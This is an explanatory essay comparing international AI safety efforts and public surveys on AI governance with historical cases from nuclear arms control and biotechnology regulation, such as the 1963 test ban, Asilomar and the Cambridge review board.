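Scientists have done more than diplomats to build common understanding, and some of their projects have included both Americans and Chinese. The largest is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, including China and the US, and by the EU, the UN and the OECD. The report reviews the evidence on what AI systems can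 do, what risks they pose and how developers can reduce those risks. It describes where the experts disagree and does not recommend policies.

This restraint makes it easier for rival governments to use the same report. American and Chinese officials can both cite its evidence on cyberattacks without accepting each other's laws. But it also makes the report less useful to ordinary readers who want to know whether a rule is any good, because the report doesn't judge the rules. At nearly 300 pages, the first edition was clearly written for officials and specialists.

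The International Dialogues on AI Safety are much smaller. Since October 2023, they have brought together senior Western and Chinese scientists, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, which is close to the example the Global Call for AI Red Lines later used. The group publishes its statements in English and Chinese, so readers can compare the terms.

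These statements show that some leading scientists in both countries share the same fears, but not that most scientists or either government shares them. The organisers chose participants who were willing to discuss extreme risks, and people who think such risks are exaggerated had less reason to come.

The Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, deals with research rather than prohibitions. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American companies and Chinese universities, met in Singapore that April and set research priorities in three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The argument for cooperation is that competitors can gain from sharing some safety research while keeping their methods for building stronger models secret. Aircraft manufacturers, for example, share information about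 accidents because passengers who are afraid of flying avoid every airline.

| | Whom did it reach directly? | What did they come to share? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Experts and officials in about 30 countries and several international bodies | A common account of the evidence |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | A few dozen senior scientists and policy experts, mainly from China and the West | Statements on the worst risks, in two languages |
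| Singapore Consensus | Over 100 researchers and officials | A list of research priorities |

All three have had some press coverage, but pollsters don't seem to have asked ordinary people whether they have heard of any of them. Awareness is probably low, since few people had heard of the EU's AI Act or of any rule in their own country. The scientists' work is still useful to the public, because it lets a journalist in Brazil, for example, check a company's statement about biological risks against a source that neither Washington nor Beijing controls.

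### What people want from an international agreement

People in several countries like the idea of an agreement on AI, but the choices they are given differ widely between surveys. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports the largest survey, of 45,135 adults in the US, the UK, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024.

They used a conjoint experiment. Respondents saw two imaginary agreements side by side and chose the one they preferred. The researchers varied four features at random:

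- how many countries took part, from 40 to 160;
- who led the drafting: the UN, the US, China, the EU, or India and Brazil together;
- who enforced the agreement, if anyone did;
- what it covered, such as user data, jobs, autonomous weapons or AI risks in general.

This makes 4 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 480 possible agreements. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. If having the UN lead the drafting made no difference, people would choose agreements with that feature half the time.

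Respondents cared most about broad participation. They also wanted some form of enforcement, and in all six countries they preferred the UN as leader. But no single feature dominated. The charts' scales run only from about 40% to 55%, so even the popular features seem to have changed the result by just a few percentage points.

When Gallego and colleagues asked people directly about their concerns, weapons and job losses came up most, yet agreements that protected personal data did best in the experiment. The researchers suggest that people may expect an agreement to work better for privacy. Respondents may also have found data protection more familiar, since many already lived under laws on it.

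Like the polls on domestic regulation, the experiment measures what people prefer rather than what they know. Respondents had to pick one of the two agreements, so their choices don't show whether they wanted an agreement at all. But they also rated each proposal separately, and the researchers describe support for global governance as considerable, and somewhat higher among young and highly educated people.

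A survey by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, gave Americans more ways to say no. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above.

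The most common answer was "none of the above". Among respondents who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. This is surprising because 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least six out of ten, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at least six. Many Americans apparently want their country to win and also want someone other than their government to share control.

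Sargent and colleagues also found that for each extra point people gave to the importance of monitoring AI, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership rather than "none of the above" were about 23% higher (e^0.208 ≈ 1.23). Someone who gave ten points would have almost three times the odds of someone who gave five. People who were more concerned about China were more likely to choose the US government, but this concern had no clear link to support for a multinational partnership.

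The paper interprets "none of the above" as having no opinion. But some respondents who chose it may have distrusted every option, which would be a much bigger problem for anyone planning an international institution. The question also asked who should *operate* the AI, and a person could want an American company to run a model and an international body to inspect it.

A Fox News (2026) poll in May asked 1,002 registered voters whether the US should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. They favoured coordination by 51% to 49%, a tie given the three-point margin of error. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone, and independents split evenly.

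| Survey | What could people choose instead of an agreement? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallego and colleagues, six countries, 2024 | Another agreement | Broad membership, UN leadership and enforcement preferred |
| Sargent and colleagues, US, 2025 | National or private control, no oversight, or none of the above | "None of the above" first, then the two partnerships |
| Fox News, US, May 2026 | The US acting independently | 51% to 49% for coordination |

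The surveys used different questions and sampled different people in different years, so they don't show that support has fallen. But support looks weakest where voters had to choose between cooperation and national independence. An American president who wanted a treaty would need two thirds of the Senate to approve it, including senators from a party most of whose voters would rather the country acted alone.

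## What did public understanding achieve in nuclear arms control?

In September 1963, after nearly a decade of public alarm about radioactive fallout, the US Senate voted 80 to 19 for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public understanding of the danger seems to have helped bring about the treaty, though a more ambitious plan to control the atomic bomb had failed in 1946, when nearly all Americans already knew about the bomb.

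Graham's *The Politics of Failure* (1989) compared more than 500 opinion surveys from 1938 to 1988 with US government decisions on arms control. Graham found that Americans were very aware of nuclear issues but knew few details. About twice as many people knew about the weapons as about the negotiations to limit them.

### 1945–46: the bomb and the plan to control it

On 12 August 1945, three days after it destroyed Nagasaki, the American government published an account of how it had built the bomb. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote in the preface to the account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, that it was intended for scientists and engineers who could explain the subject to their fellow citizens. When Princeton University Press published it as a book in September, all 60,000 copies sold on the first day, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb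 Achieved a Misinformation Coup*.

The Smyth Report also helped officials keep secrets. Officials had begun discussing such a publication by March 1944, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Smyth Report chemical weapon coverup* (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2017). Smyth later recalled that the people responsible for secrecy also wanted an extensive report. Too many people had worked on the bomb for complete secrecy, and an official account would limit what anyone else could reveal. Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* (2021) describes how scientists then used the report as a guide to what they could safely discuss.

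Some of those scientists also wanted to influence the law. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers help run atomic energy and imposed harsh penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from the wartime laboratories went to Washington and briefed legislators and reporters. They asked the public whether civilians or generals should control atomic energy, a question that anyone could answer. Tens of thousands of people wrote to Congress, which passed a different bill, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

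The act gave control to a commission of five civilians. But it also kept the army's rigid controls on information and created a category of secrets called "Restricted Data", according to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. The campaign therefore won civilian control, the question the public understood, but lost much of the argument about secrecy, which was harder to explain. The letter writers were also a small minority of the population, so the act is better evidence for what an active minority can do than for the effect of wide understanding.

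The plan for international control was much more complicated. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own uranium mines and run the factories that could make material for bombs. A country that built its own such factory would be breaking the rule, whatever the factory's stated purpose. President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position at the United Nations. Baruch cut back international ownership, added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that the Soviet Union should not be able to veto that punishment. The Soviet government rejected the plan.

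Surveys from June and August 1946 show how little of this had reached the public. *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (Cottrell and Eberhart, 1948) reports the results of these surveys, which were conducted before and after American nuclear tests at Bikini, an atoll in the Pacific. In an earlier summary, Eberhart (1947) reported that 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb. A third could not say what the United Nations was for, even in terms as general as "to work for peace", including one in five of those who said they had voted in 1944.

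People who knew about the United Nations were overwhelmingly against letting it control the bomb. Most thought the proposal meant that America would give the secret of the bomb to foreign countries. Many had just said that other countries would soon be able to make a bomb anyway, but they did not connect this with international control. Half the respondents said they weren't worried about the bomb at all, usually because they thought worrying was useless or because, as one put it, "I let the government worry about it."

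Graham thinks this misunderstanding contributed a good deal to the plan's failure. In the surveys he collected, large majorities wanted negotiations, but equally large majorities opposed sharing the secret. Opponents of international control followed the polls closely and told reporters that its supporters wanted to give the secret away. The supporters knew little about public opinion and spent their time denying this accusation.

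But Graham also argues that public opinion helped to start the talks. Most of Truman's cabinet opposed international control and no pressure group had much access to him, so Graham concludes that the push came from the British prime minister and from public support for negotiations. This argument by elimination is weak, because it depends on Graham having thought of every possible cause. A better informed American public might have led the United States to make a more generous offer, but Stalin would probably have refused that too, because the Soviet Union was building its own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors.

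### 1954–63: fallout and the test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew later died. People around the world learned that a test could harm someone far away. In 1955 only 17% of Americans could explain what fallout was, but by 1961, 56% could. Graham found no larger increase in public knowledge on any nuclear issue.

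Some of this knowledge came from scientists outside the government. In St. Louis, a group of scientists and other residents began collecting baby teeth in the late 1950s to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout. Rain carried it onto pastures, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. The body stores strontium in bones and teeth because the element behaves like calcium. Baby teeth form around the time of birth, so the researchers could estimate from each tooth how much strontium-90 a child had absorbed at that age.

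The physician Louise Reiss led the project, and volunteers organised "Tooth Roundups" in schools. They collected almost 15,000 teeth in the first year and almost 300,000 by 1970, according to the Becker Medical Library. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the federal government helped pay for the laboratory, which began work only in 1961. The first results that year indicated that strontium-90 levels had almost tripled since testing began, according to *Baby Tooth Survey* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

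Eric Reiss, a physician and Louise Reiss's husband, presented results from the baby tooth survey to the Senate in support of the treaty, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. Some accounts go further and treat the teeth as the reason for the treaty. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* reports that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, and that these findings went to President Kennedy and the Senate, "leading to the signing" of the treaty. But Kennedy and the senators can only have seen the earlier and much smaller increase. Children usually start to lose their baby teeth at about six, so researchers could not have measured many teeth from children born in 1963 until around 1969.

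Polls also give little support to the idea that fear of fallout turned Americans against testing. In 1957, 52% thought fallout was dangerous, but in 1961, 61% thought there was not yet enough of it in the air to be dangerous. Between 1958 and 1963, only about 10% to 20% gave fallout as their reason for supporting a treaty or an end to testing.

The public's position was clearer than many politicians realised. In 1955 pollsters asked whether the US should stop testing hydrogen bombs, and 80% said no. They then asked these people whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia, to agree to stop, and 62% of them said yes. Since 62% of 80% is about 50%, Graham could divide the public into four groups:

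| Position in 1955 | Share of the public |
|---|---|
| The US should stop testing | 15% |
| The US should continue, but sign an agreement if Russia and the others do | 50% |
| The US should continue and sign nothing | 27% |
| No opinion | 8% |

About 65% would have accepted an agreement with the Soviet Union to stop testing, while only 15% wanted the US to stop on its own. A campaigner who saw only the second figure would have thought the cause hopeless. The Democratic candidate Adlai Stevenson made a similar mistake in the 1956 election when he called for an end to large hydrogen bomb tests without making clear that the Soviet Union would have to stop too. President Eisenhower, who had access to confidential polls, attacked the proposal as one-sided and won easily.

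Eisenhower came to support a test ban in his second term. By 1957 American scientists had shown that they could test large weapons underground, so ending atmospheric tests would restrict the military less. Some opponents of a ban left his administration. He also mentioned public opinion as a reason to negotiate, but two years of controversy after the *Lucky Dragon* had not been enough to start talks.

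Diplomacy shaped much of the treaty's terms. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and made them more eager to reach an agreement. Kennedy wanted to ban all tests, but American experts doubted that they could detect every underground test from outside the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government would not accept enough inspections on its territory. In May 1963 a private count showed that a ban on all tests would fall ten votes short in the Senate. Negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty.

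Kennedy campaigned hard for the test ban treaty. In a televised address on 26 July 1963 he described the danger of fallout to children not yet born, and he worked to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces. In polls that summer and autumn, between 60% and more than 80% of Americans supported the treaty. His speeches probably helped, but support for an agreement with the Soviet Union had already averaged 67% in surveys since 1955.

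These polls may have mattered most to wavering senators. With 99 senators voting, 34 could have blocked the treaty. Twenty-three had regularly opposed Kennedy on related issues, so opponents needed only 11 more votes. Graham argues that the polls convinced senators they had nothing to gain from a long fight.

The terms of the treaty fit both the diplomatic explanation and the public's fear of fallout, so they can't show which counted for more. The treaty banned the tests that caused most of the fallout and allowed the ones that caused little, as one would expect if public fear had determined the rule. But the tests that harmed the public were also the easiest to detect. A test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that another country's aircraft can collect, which is how the US discovered the first Soviet bomb in 1949.

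The US carried out most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after 1963. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) credit the tooth survey with an important part in the treaty's ratification, but acknowledge that the treaty did not slow the nuclear build-up. Protest against testing faded once the tests moved underground. People had understood that fallout could hurt their children, and once that danger receded, far fewer of them objected to the arms race itself. Public understanding seems to have made the treaty easier to ratify, but it gave the government little reason to go further.

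### The 1980s: a demand in one sentence

The arms race became a mass political issue again around 1980. Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the US and the Soviet Union agree to a "mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons" and of the missiles and aircraft that carried them. Her proposal avoided Stevenson's mistake because the word "mutual" made it immediately clear that both sides would have to stop.

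The freeze campaign grew quickly. Up to a million people marched in New York on 12 June 1982. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and nine approved it. The House of Representatives passed a version of it in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected it. President Reagan opposed the freeze throughout and won 49 of the 50 states in 1984.

The campaign's supporters did not necessarily know much about existing policy. In 1984 the pollsters Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble reported in *Foreign Affairs* that about four in five Americans thought their country would use nuclear weapons only if an enemy used them first. In fact, the US was prepared to use them first if the Soviet army invaded Western Europe. Someone who didn't know this could still sensibly want both countries to stop building weapons, but could hardly judge the objection that a freeze would leave Western Europe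 dependent on the US threat to use nuclear weapons first.

Historians disagree about what the movement achieved. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a long history of protest against nuclear weapons, gives it much of the credit for Reagan's shift from talking about fighting a nuclear war to negotiating disarmament. The timing lends some support to his view. In April 1982, as the freeze campaign was growing, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. He started talks on long-range weapons two months later.

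Others argue that the important change took place in the Soviet Union, and that American protesters had little to do with it. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, but he reached no major agreement until Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow in 1985. By then the American campaign had lost much of its strength. The treaty the two leaders signed in December 1987 also went beyond a freeze, and their countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it.

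Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) complicates that argument, because it describes how Western scientists and campaigners influenced Gorbachev's advisers directly. If he is right, the protests may have had part of their effect in Moscow. The movement still seems unlikely to have determined the terms of any agreement. It probably made Reagan more willing to negotiate, but that was much less than the campaign was asking for.

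### The norm against using nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A treaty that came into force in 2021 forbids their use, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so those states' restraint rests on fear of retaliation, habit or a norm against use. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued for the norm as an explanation in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), which compares American decisions about using nuclear weapons in the wars against Japan, in Korea, in Vietnam and in the Gulf in 1991.

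Tannenwald found that American leaders treated the atomic bomb as just another weapon in 1945. By the Korean War, some of them felt held back from using it. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained in 1953 of a "false distinction" between nuclear weapons and others, and wanted to break it down. In Vietnam, the US accepted defeat by a country that had no nuclear weapons rather than use its own. In the 1991 Gulf War, officials hardly considered using them. Tannenwald attributes much of this change to protest movements and to diplomacy at the United Nations. Even leaders who had no moral objection to using nuclear weapons had to expect outrage at home and abroad.

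If she is right, public opinion enforced a simple rule for decades. American officials in 1950 were less sure it would. NSC-68, a secret policy paper, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, and that more people in other countries would doubt it was just (quoted in Schwartz, 2024).

Later experimental results were close to that prediction. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether Americans thought using nuclear weapons was wrong or merely unwise. Respondents read about a terrorist group's weapons laboratory, which the US could attack with conventional or nuclear weapons. The researchers varied how likely each weapon was to succeed. *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (Washington Monthly, 2011) explains that if people regard an act as taboo, a practical advantage should hardly change their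 minds.

About one in five respondents preferred a nuclear strike when the nuclear and conventional weapons were equally likely to work, but about half did when the nuclear weapon was twice as likely to work. Most of those who still opposed a nuclear strike seemed to fear setting a precedent that could lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against Americans.

In July 2015 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tried a harder case, which they modelled on Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima. Respondents read a news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war, as Stanford News (2017) describes. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, at a cost of about 20,000 American lives, or bomb an Iranian city to end the war. Different groups read about different bombs:

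| Air strike | Iranian civilians killed | Share who preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |

The percentages come from The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, which also reports that about 59% would have approved if the president had ordered either nuclear strike. Evidently, some people who would not have chosen the strike themselves would have supported a president who did. In August 1945, 85% approved of the bombing of Japan.

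Sagan and Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, concluded that Americans had developed no taboo against using nuclear weapons or killing civilians. Their respondents showed some aversion to nuclear weapons, since a nuclear strike was 11 points less popular than a conventional one that killed as many people. But killing 20 times as many civilians reduced support by only another 8 points. In another version of the scenario, the US could end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader keep a spiritual role, yet more than 40% still preferred to kill 100,000 people, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*.

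Lawfare reports that in another set of experiments, in the US and India, people did not judge foreign governments more harshly than their own, contrary to what the officials of 1950 had expected. Between 37% and 54% supported nuclear strikes even when another country carried them out. However, none of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to worry about retaliation.

Defenders of the taboo can reply that Tannenwald studied what leaders said and did, so a survey of ordinary voters can't refute her account directly. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011) argues that politicians and the public differ, since almost nobody in Washington was seriously proposing a nuclear attack on Iran. So the taboo could survive among the few people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons, even if most voters never absorbed it.

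Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticise the experiments for using invented stories that leave out the politics of a real decision. In a real crisis, voters would hear generals, allies and opposition politicians argue about the strike, and would see pictures of its victims afterwards. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (*International Organization*, 2025) objects more broadly that the survey research rests on a poor theory of why countries have not used nuclear weapons.

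These replies are reasonable, but accepting them means giving up part of the claim that the public enforces the norm. If a president expected outrage in 1965, the norm would have held even if he overestimated it. A norm that depends on that expectation is fragile, because a president who has read the surveys knows that many voters would accept a nuclear strike if he told them it would save American soldiers.

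### What made some nuclear rules easier to keep?

Graham concluded that once more than 80% of the public supports a policy, political opposition to it collapses. By that rule, we would expect the US to already have a law on independent safety standards for AI companies, which 86% supported in the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026. But the senators of 1963 had to vote publicly for or against a finished treaty.

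The nuclear rules and proposals also differed in ways that had little to do with how many people supported them.

| Rule or proposal | What harm could people picture? | Can one sentence state it? | Could other countries detect a breach from outside? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control, 1946 | The destruction of a city | No | No, they needed inspectors in mines and factories | Failed |
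| Ban on tests above ground, 1963 | Fallout in milk and children's teeth | Yes | Yes | Adopted |
| Ban on all tests, 1963 | Fallout, but little of it from underground tests | Yes | Not reliably | Dropped |
| Freeze, 1982 | Nuclear war | Yes | Partly, since satellites could see missile silos but not inside factories | Not adopted |
| No use in war | The destruction of a city | Yes | Yes, at once | Kept since 1945 |

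The two rules that lasted each addressed a visible harm, set a simple prohibition and gave outsiders a way to detect a breach. Five cases are too few to prove that a rule needs all three. The detection column alone is enough to predict every outcome, so public understanding may have mattered less than campaigners for these rules believed.

Rules for frontier AI are often weaker on all three points. The attack on Hugging Face gave people a harm they could picture, but nobody has yet seen a model help to start an epidemic. A ban on self-replication can be stated in one sentence, but an inspector would need a more detailed rule to test for it. Detection depends on which activity the rule covers. If a company released a forbidden model to the public, outsiders would know within hours, much as they could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere. If it only trained the model and used it internally,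 they might never find out, and a treaty against that would need the kind of inspections the Soviet Union refused in 1963.

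## What did public understanding achieve in biotechnology?

Biotechnology shows more directly than arms control whether ordinary people can master a technical rule, because several governments asked members of the public to study a question before deciding it. In other cases, experts wrote the rules largely among themselves, and some experts did not know the rules of their own field.

### Asilomar: scientists write the rules

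In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They often grew the combination, called recombinant DNA, in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. A colleague pointed out that the virus could make human cells look like tumour cells, and Berg dropped the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to suspend two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment and called for an international meeting on the dangers.

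The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg chose the roughly 150 participants, about 90 of them American. Fredrickson was not a neutral observer, because he directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, from 1975 to 1981. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they file no stories until the conference ended. They could record the sessions to help them write, but not broadcast the tapes. The scientists could therefore argue without press coverage during the conference, but the public heard about the proposed rules only after the scientists had agreed on them.

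In the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the participants agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. These included physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Scientists were not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being. Only four or five people voted against the statement. One of them, Stanley Cohen, protested that he couldn't support a text he had not seen in its final wording. An NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

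Critics have long complained that the organisers of the Asilomar conference reduced a broad question to one of laboratory safety. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that David Baltimore, the virologist who opened the conference, called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, then said the meeting would not deal with that use. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter demanding that the public take part in the decisions. Nobody from the group attended, and the participants never formally discussed the letter. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, later said that most people just read it and threw it away.

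Scientists disagreed about who should decide which research to allow. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that radicals wanted the public to help choose. Moderates also wanted open discussion, but thought scientists should take the lead because they had the expertise to weigh the risks. Some scientists also wanted to protect their field. *Trust in Science*, a paper on gene editing, quotes Berg's recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

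The conference was short of expertise even on safety. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience with dangerous germs. They admitted they had too little. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky later suggested that the organisers could have invited specialists in infectious disease and groups concerned with workers' health, but he accepted that a wider meeting might have lost control of the issues. The 150 participants had only three and a half days, and they might well have agreed on nothing if they had also had to settle questions about biological warfare.

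### Cambridge: a board of citizens

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard planned it for P3, the second-highest of four levels of physical containment in the NIH guidelines issued that June. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that Harvard announced a public meeting about the building in a local newspaper's small ads, without mentioning recombinant DNA. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard".

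After two public hearings, the City Council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained that he rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists because he thought it would be very hard to find any who knew the subject and had not made up their minds.

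He instead appointed nine residents, none of whom did biological research. They included a nun, a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from both sides like a jury. The board could hire consultants, ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for reports, and demand the laboratory's plans.

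In December 1976 the members agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead, but under stricter conditions than the federal ones. The council voted 9–0 on 7 February 1977 to make their proposals law. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required researchers to follow the NIH guidelines and added several rules:

- Nobody could do experiments that needed more containment than a P3 laboratory combined with bacteria of a safety grade called EK2. The NIH allowed such work in P4 laboratories.
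- Every P3 experiment had to use EK2 bacteria. The NIH let researchers use less weakened bacteria for some P3 work.
- The safety committee at each institution had to include a technician and a local resident whom the city had approved.
- Institutions had to train all laboratory staff, try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
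- If the NIH relaxed its rules for an experiment, a new city committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge.

A laboratory that broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close it.

The second rule required the board to understand how the two kinds of containment work together. A strain qualified as EK2 only if tests indicated that no more than about one cell in 100 million would preserve the added DNA outside the laboratory. If a laboratory leaked a million such cells, the expected number that would preserve it was at most about 0.01. Residents had a reason to ask for both sealed rooms and weakened bacteria, because the rooms limit how much leaks and the bacteria make a leak less harmful.

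The Harvard Crimson reported that the board took its additional restrictions from other groups that had studied the subject. But choosing between expert proposals also takes understanding, and both George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, told the newspaper that the board's work had impressed them. Other scientists were unhappy with the result. Scheffler quotes a letter in which Baltimore, who worked at MIT, complained that the city had forbidden research that was "legal by NIH" standards.

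This is the best evidence from any of these cases that laypeople can master a technical rule, although the board was not typical of the public. Sullivan had picked its members, and several had worked in health care or local government. One member, Krimsky, was sympathetic to Science for the People. Nobody tested what the members had learned. The other 100,000 or so people in Cambridge did not learn the subject from the board's 35 meetings and had to rely on its judgement.

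Within a few years the city had almost forgotten its rule. By 1979 the new committee had lost too many members to enforce anything. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory, and the correspondence revealed that the council had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978.

Biogen nevertheless helped the city revive it. The company wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and one of its executives wrote that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while neighbouring towns were still uncertain. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had never debated the subject. About 200 residents turned up to question the plan, and an alderman asked why they should feel calm about something that had frightened the scientists five years earlier. The company gave up on the site and later moved to Cambridge.

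Scheffler argues that local rules helped the industry grow around Boston by making public opposition more predictable for investors. That is plausible, but the universities would have attracted companies anyway. By 1982 Cambridge also badly wanted jobs and tax revenue. When Biogen applied to expand that year, no residents came to object, and Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at the hearing but wanted him there. Residents may have trusted the rules by then, or cared more about the local economy.

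### A limit that anyone can count

The first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978, and doctors could now study human embryos in a dish. The British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on what the law should allow. Its 1984 report recommended that no one keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

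At about 15 days, a faint line called the primitive streak appears in the embryo. Until then the embryo can still split into twins, so some people think an individual human being can't exist any earlier. The committee accepted that development is continuous and that no single stage matters more than the others, but it thought Parliament had to set a precise limit to calm public anxiety. Warnock later defended using a number of days by saying that everybody can count to 14. An inspector can check that limit with only the date of fertilisation and a calendar, whereas a rule against research on embryos "that may feel pain" would have started an argument over every experiment.

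The 14-day limit on embryo research took years to gain enough support. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all embryo research, and in 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban it, though the bill ran out of time. Supporters of research then spent five years explaining what early embryos are and what doctors could learn from them. In April 1990 doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid inherited disease. Days later, the House of Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days. The explanations probably helped, but so did the prospect of healthy children for families with a history of such diseases.

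About a dozen countries, including Australia and Canada, put the same limit into law, and the US and China have it in guidelines. The limit was easy to obey for decades because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 teams in England and the US reached 12 or 13 days and stopped the experiments to respect the limit. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many scientists follow, removed work beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. It set no new limit, but said that a review body could consider individual proposals where national law allowed them and the public broadly supported the change. British law did not change, so a researcher in Britain still risked prison for passing 14 days.

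One view is that the 2021 change damaged trust, because scientists had accepted the limit while it did not restrict their work and wanted to move it once they could reach it. The opposite view is that Warnock's committee chose the limit to suit the science of 1984, and that studying embryos between two and four weeks old could help doctors understand miscarriage and birth defects. A limit counted in days is also hard to apply to the embryo-like structures that scientists can now grow from stem cells, because these have no date of fertilisation from which to count.

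Warnock could explain her 14-day limit by pointing to a change in the embryo, but no comparable change occurs in an AI model when its training passes California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Mitochondrial donation

Britain faced a related question a generation later. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have 37 genes, compared with about 20,000 in the nucleus. Mothers pass these genes to their children, and faults in them can cause severe disease. Doctors in Newcastle wanted to move the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child would inherit a little DNA from a third person, and a girl could pass it on to her own children.

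In 2012 the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, consulted the public. It held workshops where recruited members of the public learned about the technique and met again to discuss it. It also surveyed just under 1,000 people face to face and invited anyone interested to attend meetings or fill in a questionnaire. The regulator reported broad support in 2013. But when the government asked for comments on draft rules in 2014, opponents outnumbered supporters by roughly 1,150 to 700. The two results are compatible, because people with strong objections are more likely to answer an open invitation.

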